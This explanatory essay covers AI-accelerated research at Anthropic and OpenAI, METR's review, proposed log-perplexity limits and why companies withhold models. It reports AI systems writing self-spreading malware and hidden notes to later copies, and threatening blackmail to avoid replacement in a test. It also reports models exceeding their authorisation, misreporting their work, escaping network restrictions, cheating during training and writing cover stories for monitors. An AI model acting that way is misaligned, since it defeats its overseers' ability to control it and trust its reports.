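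Even an accurate answer of 12 would be compatible with a company that moves only twice as fast. If AI speeds up a share *a* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

The overall speed-up depends heavily on how much of the work AI cannot yet accelerate. If half of the time between one model and the next goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half goes on waiting for training runs and experiments to finish, development is 1.85 times faster overall. Even an infinitely fast assistant would only make it 2 times faster. If AI could make 80% of the work 12 times faster, development would be 3.75 times faster. These shares are illustrative, since Anthropic hasn't published the real ones.

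This is why METR looked for bottlenecks. It saw no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would seriously limit Anthropic's progress within 12 months. But it had little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. If the bottlenecks turn out to be weak, better models could speed up the research that produces still better ones, and the rate of acceleration could increase.

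The size of the effect surprised people who study it. According to TheZvi, who had not expected them to be surprised, METR's team had not anticipated substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Because the result went against METR's expectations, it is less likely that the researchers simply found what they were looking for.

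### What Anthropic redacted

METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic's redactions. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast the company's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

With the full report, other experts could have weighed the redacted evidence and perhaps reached a different view of the 80%, for example. They can dispute the AECI analysis, which is public, but not the evidence that persuaded METR most. The full report would still not have settled every argument. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

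Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer and a co-founder, defended the redactions. He wrote that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right choice, though the company was still assessing the pros and cons.

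The second reason is a good one for withholding research techniques but a weaker one for withholding summary figures, because a competitor that knows how fast Anthropic's algorithms have improved learns little about how to improve its own. OpenAI published figures of roughly this kind in November. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the redactions, argued that OpenAI's decision showed the numbers could not be very sensitive commercially. He suspects that METR's unredacted report contains the equivalent figures for Anthropic, but says he has no inside information. TheZvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for METR's access. He also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

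On 5 November McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its rate of progress "in the coming weeks". Anthropic went public later that month and entered a quiet period, lasting until 14 December, which restricts what a newly listed company can say. TheZvi expects Anthropic to have difficulty publishing figures like OpenAI's before then, and the same rules could affect the promised analysis.

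### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The promised analysis matters partly because of a dispute over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

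Anthropic was less definite in the private report. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are consistent with 1.97, but a reader of the public report would not have guessed how close the company was to a factor of two.

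METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. After reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, it seemed to Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, that the company had already passed the point of "dramatic acceleration".

The two sides may disagree partly because they are measuring different things. METR's estimate of 1.9 includes every cause of faster progress, whereas Anthropic's statement in August concerned the speed-up from AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would raise the rate to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). At that share, AI would have doubled the rate by itself only if the total acceleration were 2.25, which is above METR's central estimate but well inside its range. On these figures, a threshold of doubling has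 roughly been reached if it counts all acceleration, but probably not if it counts only AI's contribution. In both cases, the uncertainty is larger than the gap between the estimate and the threshold.

In May 2026, METR (2026) had already found problems with Anthropic's February risk report, which used a staff survey as evidence on automated research. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR recommended a bigger sample, more finely graded answers and other sources of evidence. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating it completely. The dispute over the August report is about this possibility, since nobody at METR or Anthropic claims that AI now runs the research by itself.

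### Log-perplexity at OpenAI

The evidence from OpenAI is the set of log-perplexity scores that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November. They come from the company alone and concern only its base models. A base model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

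log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the test text, *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, and so on up to the last. A correct token given a probability of 1 adds nothing to the score, because the logarithm of 1 is zero, and one given a probability near 0 adds a lot.

The score converts into the average probability the model gives the correct token, which is *e* to the power of minus the log-perplexity. This is a geometric average, so low probabilities pull it down more than they would an ordinary average. If a model gives the correct token a 90% probability in one case and 20% in another, the ordinary average is 55% but the geometric average is about 42%.

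OpenAI didn't state the base of its logarithms, so the table assumes natural logarithms, which are conventional in machine learning. The table also includes a score from Microsoft and the range where Pachocki expects the next major abilities.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 44% |
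| OpenAI model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Pachocki's expected range for further new abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% |

If OpenAI used base-2 logarithms instead, the three OpenAI models would average about 50%, 53% and 59%. The order and trend would be the same.

A rise from 40% to 47% applies to every token, so its effect compounds. Over a 100-token passage, a difference of 0.15 in log-perplexity means the better model gives it about 3.3 million times as much probability. Small improvements on single tokens can therefore reflect much better modeling of how a long piece of code fits together.

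Most of the recent improvement came suddenly. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, and base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3, according to TheZvi. The lines Cotra and Denain fitted for METR are about seven times as steep after early 2026 as before. The measure misses OpenAI's earlier gains from post-training, so this does not mean that OpenAI as a whole was advancing seven times as fast.

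Pachocki's explanation also differs from METR's. He attributes the steep part of OpenAI's curve mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation, though AI had made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models. At Anthropic, METR ruled out faster growth in compute and credited AI with most of the change. The two companies may have sped up for different reasons, or one of the explanations may be wrong. OpenAI's curve supports the view that progress inside companies accelerated in 2026, but it is poor evidence that AI caused it.

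### Pachocki's proposed limits

Pachocki wants AI companies to use log-perplexity to control the pace of development. They would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit to not crossing it until they reached a specific safety milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits and milestones would follow. Companies would also agree on how to test such models and challenge their safety cases by the time staff first used them.

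He worries that AI might transform pretraining research as suddenly as it has transformed mathematics. He thinks this could happen as early as 2027 and that work on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

There may not be much time to agree on a limit. At the recent rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would fall from 0.76 to between 0.70 and 0.68 in about five to six months. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would take roughly three years. Both estimates assume the fitted trends continue, and the steeper trend is based on less than a year of data.

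The idea received a good deal of support. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, preferred limits on perplexity to limits on compute because much of the current acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. A cap on compute would not stop a company from building a better model with the same number of chips. Cotra called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit.

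Microsoft supplied the first comparable figure from another company. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI work, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base and said this was close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores can be compared directly because OpenAI had let Microsoft use its test data and the two companies split text into tokens in the same way. Suleyman acknowledged that this was a special case.

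#### Objections to the measure

Most companies use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose that two models predict a file of 1,000 bytes equally well and that each has a total error of 200. If one tokeniser splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the first model scores 0.8 and the second 1.0. Suleyman suggested bits per byte as a remedy, which divides the total error by the length of the file instead of the number of tokens:

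bits per byte = total error ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Both models then score about 0.29.

The same problem could affect OpenAI's own curve, because the company changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. TheZvi notes a concern that the published scores may not correct for this. An uncorrected change might distort the comparison between GPT-4 and its successors, but it could not explain the steep improvement in 2026 if the recent models all use the same tokeniser.

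The choice of test data causes further problems. OpenAI measured its models on its internal codebase, which other companies do not normally have. Companies also train on different mixtures of text, and a model trained mostly on code will predict code better than an equally capable model trained mostly on books. Pachocki accepts that this makes companies hard to compare, and that GPT-2 and GPT-3 would look worse on code than they were in general. OpenAI's small held-out sample makes its results noisier, and even a little accidental overlap with the training data could make a model look better than it is.

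A more basic weakness, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that the measure omits post-training. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 could have allowed almost three years of further progress, including the first reasoning models. Any limit would therefore need a second measure that covers post-training. Pachocki mentions "other measurements" but does not specify them.

Nobody knows how low the score can go, either. Some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model, because the writer could have chosen several equally good words. If the lowest possible score were 0.60, a model that improved from 0.76 to 0.68 would have removed half of its avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same improvement would have removed less than a fifth. A company near the minimum could make large practical gains while its score barely moved.

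These problems mainly make it harder to compare companies and to set a limit. They matter less for tracking one company's base models over time, if the company keeps the test data and the tokeniser the same. TheZvi therefore asked Anthropic and Google to publish their scores even if nobody could yet compare them between companies. He also doubts that log-perplexity explains as much as Pachocki suggests. OpenAI's mathematical results improved as the score fell, but nearly everything else about the models was improving too.

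### The companies' measures of automation

Anthropic and OpenAI have also tried to measure how much of their research AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. Benjamin Todd, quoted by TheZvi, extrapolates that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. This assumes the remaining tasks will be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter, although a company would naturally start with the easiest ones.

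The share of work that AI leads is also a poor guide to how fast models improve. If Claude took over a quarter of the research but worked at the same speed and standard as the people it replaced, Anthropic would save on labour without progressing any faster. But AI could speed up research a great deal by assisting researchers, without leading any of the work, and METR found that most of the help at Anthropic was of this kind.

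OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that can complete, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the company says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express.

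The writer and technologist Ramez Naam doubts that AI research is accelerating rapidly. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, rising benchmark scores may be a poor guide to how well AI does the actual job. METR gives a similar caution about well-specified tasks. Naam's reading is also compatible with Pachocki's view that automation explains only a smaller part of OpenAI's recent progress. It has little bearing on Anthropic, where METR examined data that Naam did not have.

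The clearest test would be to compare how several generations of models perform on the same research tasks, but that may become harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update on public models dated 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

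## Why do companies keep models and information to themselves?

Developers make money by selling access to their models, so they lose sales when they keep a finished model internal. They do this when they expect the downsides of release to outweigh the lost sales. Release can lead to accidents or misuse, tie up scarce chips, and help competitors. Withholding information loses them far fewer sales, because a company can sell a model without explaining how it built it.

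### Reasons to hold back a model

Companies most often delay releasing a model because they haven't finished testing it. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version, which had tried to write self-spreading malware and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic added safeguards and monitoring to the version it released, according to BNN Bloomberg's *New AI model left hidden notes for itself* (2025).

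Testing also becomes less conclusive as models improve. In August 2026 Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer detected gains in capability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). When this happens, a company has to develop harder tests or release the model on weaker evidence.

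Companies may withhold a model that works as intended because people could misuse it. OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2 in 2019 because it could write convincing fake news. Some researchers approved, while others dismissed the decision as publicity, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities, but expected rivals to release similar models within six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). If that estimate is right, the restriction gives defenders some time to fix their software, but other models will soon have similar abilities.

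A company can also release a model but restrict one type of ability. When OpenAI announced a broad release of GPT-6 Astra, it initially limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Unreliable behaviour differs from misuse because it can harm a customer who makes an innocent request. A model asked to tidy a database might delete records it had no permission to touch and then report that all went well. Such mistakes do more harm as models become able to do more without supervision.

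Some models cost too much to run for companies to sell them widely. A $20 monthly subscription, for example, would cover 1,000 answers that cost 2 cents each to produce, but only 10 that cost $2. Anthropic expected Mythos Preview to be "very expensive" to serve and wanted to make it more efficient before a general release, according to *AI 162 visions of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

An expensive model can still be useful for training cheaper ones. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a large model's answers. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability and costs far less to run, so customers benefit from the larger model without using it. Axios reports that Anthropic's staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic may have used some of that data to train smaller models, but the data's purpose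 isn't public.

Competitors can use distillation too. Anyone who buys a model's answers can collect them as training data, although the leading companies' terms of service forbid using them to build rival models. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had done so. Keeping a model internal is the surest protection. Selling it only to approved customers is less secure, but it lets the developer decide which other companies may benefit. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* calls this ability a new form of power.

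Finally, a company can't use the same chips to serve customers and to train models or run experiments at the same time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that serving customers took 44% of OpenAI's computing power in 2025. An analyst at Epoch AI calculated that a training run 100 times the size of GPT-4's pretraining would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Serving a popular model therefore slows work on its successor, unless the company can use the revenue to buy more chips.

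### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but dropped the plan on 28 September. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said on the record that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

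In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or misreported what it had done. It also gave up less often on difficult tasks than before. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the same training produced both the persistence and the misbehavior, OpenAI could not remove the misbehavior without risking the persistence.

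A named official explained the decision, so the general reason is well sourced, but outsiders can't tell whether the model fell slightly short or failed badly. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the Journal's report didn't name them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

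The cancellation came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a new model would have been most useful for publicity. This makes the safety explanation more believable, though an agent that exceeds its instructions would also have been a bad product. People describing the decision sometimes confuse it with an incident on 20 September, when a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint notes that OpenAI told the press this was a different model.

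Jain's reasons were about releasing to users, for which OpenAI has a particularly high bar. Shelving a release doesn't in itself stop employees from using the model or the company from building the next one. OpenAI's data from November already include a GPT-6.2.

### The Axios report of 24 November

Mills reported that doubts about release had spread well beyond one model and that, according to her sources, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources gave two main reasons. First, a capable model may learn during reinforcement learning to get high scores by cheating or bypassing its safeguards. Second, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring it, which undermines the monitoring that developers have relied on to catch misbehaviour.

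All of these claims come from unnamed people. There are more than two dozen of them, so the article is unlikely to reflect one employee's grievance. But Mills doesn't say how many work at each company or have used the models themselves, and some of her sources on the debate are outsiders. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to call a reporter, so the article is good evidence that serious concern exists, but we can't reliably judge from it how common that concern is.

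The sources also disagreed about the remedy. One of the article's headlines calls the models "too powerful to ever release", but some insiders think the control problems can be fixed. Others want the companies to stop training new models. A model that nobody can control would be dangerous even if only employees used it.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson said that a particular model was too dangerous to release.

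Mills also described a possible compromise, in which companies keep their strongest models internal and sell products built on them for business, science and mathematics. A drug company, for example, could pay for a list of promising molecules without being able to query the model that produced it. This would bring in revenue while giving competitors much less to copy.

### Would automated research end public releases?

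In 2025 Stix and colleagues argued that developers might eventually release much less, or nothing. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most expensive workers. If a model could do their job, a company with hundreds of researchers might have the equivalent of tens of millions, and their work could be worth far more than customers would pay for the model. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had given 2029 as his median estimate for when his own job would be fully automated.

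Stix and colleagues expected a leading company to restrict both its models and information about them until it was far enough ahead of its rivals. They reasoned that a company with automated researchers would improve its models faster, but if it sold those models, its rivals could use them for their own research. They added that a developer has less commercial reason to make a model safe and reliable when nobody outside the company is using it.

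Even so, internal use isn't a sufficient reason to withhold a model. Employees and customers can use copies of the same model at the same time, so the developer has to choose between them only if chips are scarce or selling access helps its rivals.

#### Revenue, investors and recruitment

A shortage of chips gives a company some reason to stop selling access to its models, but the revenue it would give up could pay for more chips. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 44 to serve customers and 56 for research. If it closed its public service, it would have all 100 units for research, about 1.8 times as many. But if it kept selling, and the revenue paid for another 100 units by the following year, it would then have 112 units for research with the same division. If it had closed the service, it would still have 100. Withholding makes sense if the company can raise the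 money elsewhere, or if it expects a year's head start to be decisive.

If Anthropic gave up its customers, it would need a great deal of money from elsewhere. Its November filing listed contractual obligations of $895.4 billion, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to TheZvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that rate, the obligations equal more than 13 years of revenue. The company can spread payments over many years and is growing quickly, but it could not afford to go without customers for long.

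Investors don't always insist on products. Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars without selling anything. According to TheZvi, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it planned to use AI to build better AI and would lose to its rivals if it failed. Holding a model back can even impress investors. Fortune's *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026) suggested that withholding Mythos could benefit the company in the long run.

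Releasing models probably helps companies recruit, since many engineers want people to use what they build and employees' shares are worth more when sales grow. However, a company can now also attract researchers with a mathematical breakthrough from a model that nobody outside the company can use. There is little public evidence on how much each of these matters to candidates.

#### The record so far

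Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence of a trend towards internal use. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a model that imitates voices, in late 2022 and made it available in early 2024. Neither case involved a model that could automate research, and the danger of cloned voices is enough to explain OpenAI's caution.

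Better evidence for Apollo's argument would be a model that passed its developer's safety tests and was affordable to serve, but that the developer still kept for research. GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests, and Mythos Preview was dangerous and expensive. Model 2 comes closest. It appears to be stronger than Mythos 5, Anthropic's staff used it heavily, and the company had no plans to release it. But Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. The improvement was also smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, and may not have justified the cost of a launch.

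Apollo's reasoning about incentives is sound, but so far companies have had stronger reasons to sell their models than to keep them to themselves. Both companies continued to release models in 2026 while their staff used better ones. That could change if AI begins to do research with little human help, or if one company gets so far ahead that it no longer fears losing customers to a rival.

### The decline in published training details

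Developers used to explain how they built their models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted both, along with the hardware, training compute and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. By 2026 frontier developers typically treated even summary measurements of pretraining as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

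The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 for what they publish about their main models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models.

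The average fell partly because the 2025 edition of the index included new questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The range of scores is more informative, because IBM's result shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business. But IBM has less to lose because it doesn't compete to build the most capable model. The large frontier developers scored in the middle, and the researchers suggested that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one. Because the index focuses on each company's main model, a developer could score well without disclosing a stronger internal one.

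OpenAI went against the trend toward secrecy in November 2026 by publishing its log-perplexity scores. According to OpenAI, Pachocki acknowledged that the scores showed competitors more clearly where the company stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Within two days, Cotra and Denain had used the 13 scores to detect an acceleration that was not obvious from OpenAI's public products.

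### Late and missing system cards

In 2023 the leading companies promised the Biden White House they would publish reports for all significant new public releases. But Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 weeks before it published any safety results, so people could use the model without knowing whether Google had tested it for dangerous abilities. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Some argue that Google kept its promise because the commitment set no deadline, according to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*.

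OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card because it was not a frontier model. If a company can decide which models its promise to publish reports covers, it can avoid reporting on a model without openly breaking that promise. The promise also applied only to public releases, so companies didn't have to report on internal models, however capable they were.

A published card isn't always useful. One independent analyst examined OpenAI's biological tests of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and could not tell from them whether the model met the company's definition of high risk. An AI governance expert called Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager", according to Today Headline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, a repost of a Fortune newsletter.

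Disclosing a model's faults can hurt a company's business. Anthropic's 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test with a fictional scenario in which the model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model frequently threatened to reveal the affair. The disclosure led to headlines about blackmail and complaints that the model could not be trusted. Today Headline suggested that other companies might respond by disclosing less. A developer that reports the most faults may simply have looked harder for them, but readers can easily conclude that its model is the worst.

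### Hidden reasoning and confidential staff

Developers often conceal the full text of a reasoning model's intermediate steps. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it showed customers a summary instead. It said it had considered user experience and competitive advantage, and wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Full reasoning is especially valuable to competitors because a smaller model trained on it can learn how to work through a problem as well as what to answer. But outside researchers need the same text to look for the deception that Mills' sources described, and a summary may omit signs of it.

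Employees know much of what companies don't publish, but confidentiality agreements restrict what they can say. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they didn't sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after the report, but ordinary duties of confidentiality remained. An employee who talks to a reporter about an unreleased model still risks being fired or sued, which is why so much of the evidence comes from unnamed people.

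Anthropic also told some of the banks that organised its stock-market listing to assign no more than four bankers to the deal. Bankers at most of the banks read documents on a platform that recorded which pages each person viewed and printed that person's name across them, according to The Korea Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026). Anthropic asked some senior bankers to limit their work with rivals, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, for six months.

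### How stock-market rules affect disclosure

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews drafts confidentially and can ask for changes. Anthropic submitted its first draft on 1 June 2026 and filed publicly on 26 October, so investors and journalists waited almost five months to see the registration statement officially.

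The IPO process made Anthropic reveal information it had not published before. Its table of contractual obligations was blank in every confidential draft and in the October filing, but the company filled it in on 2 November, according to The National Law Review. The filing also contains about 94 pages of risks, including a catastrophic AI incident too costly to insure against, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Jarvis (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* that the filing mentions existential risks to humanity.

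These warnings are less informative than they sound. Lawyers include every plausible danger because shareholders may sue over one that the company failed to mention. Readers who learn that models "may" behave in harmful ways still don't know how often they have done so. The rules are designed to protect investors, who need to know about debts and lawsuits but not necessarily about an internal model's test results.

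Financial claims get an independent check that claims about AI capabilities usually lack. Between drafts, Anthropic added caveats to its figure for run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) infers that the SEC asked for such changes, although the SEC's letters were not yet public. No regulator reviews a system card in this way before a company publishes it.

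The same rules can discourage voluntary disclosure. Besides observing its quiet period, Anthropic has to consider Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which allows investors to sue if a registration statement contains a false statement or omits something important. If the company now published its log-perplexity scores, investors could ask why they weren't in the S-1 and challenge every choice behind the scores. This is TheZvi's explanation for Anthropic's silence, and the company hasn't confirmed it.

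Microsoft, which has been listed for decades, published its own score within days of OpenAI's. A listing therefore doesn't generally prevent such disclosures, though they are riskier in the weeks around an offering. If Anthropic still hasn't published comparable figures several months after the quiet period ends, securities law will be a much weaker excuse.

### Why successes become public first

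Companies control when outsiders learn about their internal models, and they have more reason to share good news quickly than bad. OpenAI announced the Erdős result in May 2026 but waited until July to disclose that the same model had escaped onto the internet, so for about two months outsiders knew only about its mathematical ability.

Some delay is reasonable, because engineers may have to close a security hole before describing it, and investigations take time. But even modest delays distort the public record. Suppose a company has one notable success and one serious failure every month, and announces successes after one month and failures after three. At any moment, the public doesn't know about one success and three failures. If both become twice as common, then after three months at that rate the public won't know about two successes and six failures.

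Selective disclosure can also understate a company's progress. Anthropic described less acceleration in its public risk report in August than in its private one. A company wants customers and investors to see rapid progress, but may prefer regulators to see slow, manageable progress. Anthropic's chief executive has called for the industry to pace itself, but, as TheZvi points out, the company warns investors in its S-1 that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

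Companies sometimes publicise bad news quickly when it makes them look careful. OpenAI told Axios first that it was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out a critical level of risk. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which had just said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The announcement let OpenAI appear more cautious than Anthropic, which is known for its caution.

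### Who benefits from secrecy?

The same decision can protect both the public and the company. Anthropic and OpenAI have both warned Washington about powerful open-weight models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observes that both would benefit from restrictions on free competitors. The danger may still be real, and because anyone can download these models, outsiders can test the claim themselves.

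Outsiders can judge a company's reasons for keeping a model internal only indirectly. A restriction is more likely to protect the public if it covers only what is dangerous. OpenAI's limits on Astra's hacking abilities come much closer to that standard than its decision to withhold nearly every technical detail about GPT-4. Unlike a recipe for making a pathogen, the number of chips used to train a model could not help an attacker.

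It also helps if the company says what would change its mind. OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and published the full model in November 2019, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. People could then compare the original warning with what happened, which they can't do when a company withholds a model indefinitely.

Sharing the withheld material with a qualified outsider is another good sign, particularly if that person can publish an unwelcome conclusion. Apollo's advice against deploying the early version of Opus 4 became public because Anthropic included it in its own report. METR was able to say that Anthropic's redactions mattered, so readers at least knew something important was missing.

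A company's reasons for secrecy are hardest for outsiders to judge when it cites both safety and competition and only its staff can examine the evidence. For example, publishing a model's full hidden reasoning would help researchers detect deception but would also help rivals copy the model. OpenAI's decision not to name the two safety evaluations on which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse is easier to judge, because naming them would probably not help attackers or competitors. Withholding the names mainly protects OpenAI from questions about how its other models performed on those evaluations.

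## Why do public tests and everyday use miss improvements?

The perception gap concerns models that people already use, so secrecy can't explain it. Most people seldom give a chatbot a task that only the newest model could do. Public tests register improvements that ordinary users miss, but only until the best models score near the top. Test results also depend on the software and safeguards around the model, and some scores make a model look more useful than it is.

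### What ordinary users notice

In *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, Lovely (2025) argued that AI was still improving quickly, but mostly at specialist work. In June 2023 the best model barely beat random guessing on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions. By September 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored higher than human experts in the relevant fields. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real faults in open-source software, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Few users would have noticed either improvement, but they could easily see that chatbots still miscounted the letters in "strawberry".

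Much of the press missed the change too. According to Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2025), Lovely's companion piece, most big news sites did not mention o3 when OpenAI announced it in December 2024, and several ran headlines the next day suggesting that AI was slowing down. Those stories had some basis, since OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had said that simply making models bigger no longer brought proportional gains. But they didn't cover the gains o3 made by spending more computing power on each answer.

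Lovely had weaker evidence that AI was already speeding up science. He originally cited a paper reporting that materials scientists with AI assistance discovered 44% more materials, but MIT later disowned the paper and TIME removed the reference, which doesn't affect the test results.

By the end of 2025, OpenAI was finding that better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user, according to a report in The Information cited in Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025). Existing models already handled everyday questions, such as which film to watch. If someone asks ten questions a day and only one in 100 is too hard for the old model, they would encounter the improvement about once every ten days, and would then have to recognise that the answer was better. According to Transformer, the year's clearest gains were in coding agents, which most journalists and policymakers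 never use.

Many people weren't using the better models available to them. Until GPT-5 came out in August 2025, ChatGPT users had to choose a reasoning model from a menu. Willison quoted figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, showing that 7% of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users used one on a given day. After the release, those shares rose to 24% and 7%, so on a typical day most users still weren't seeing what a reasoning model could do.

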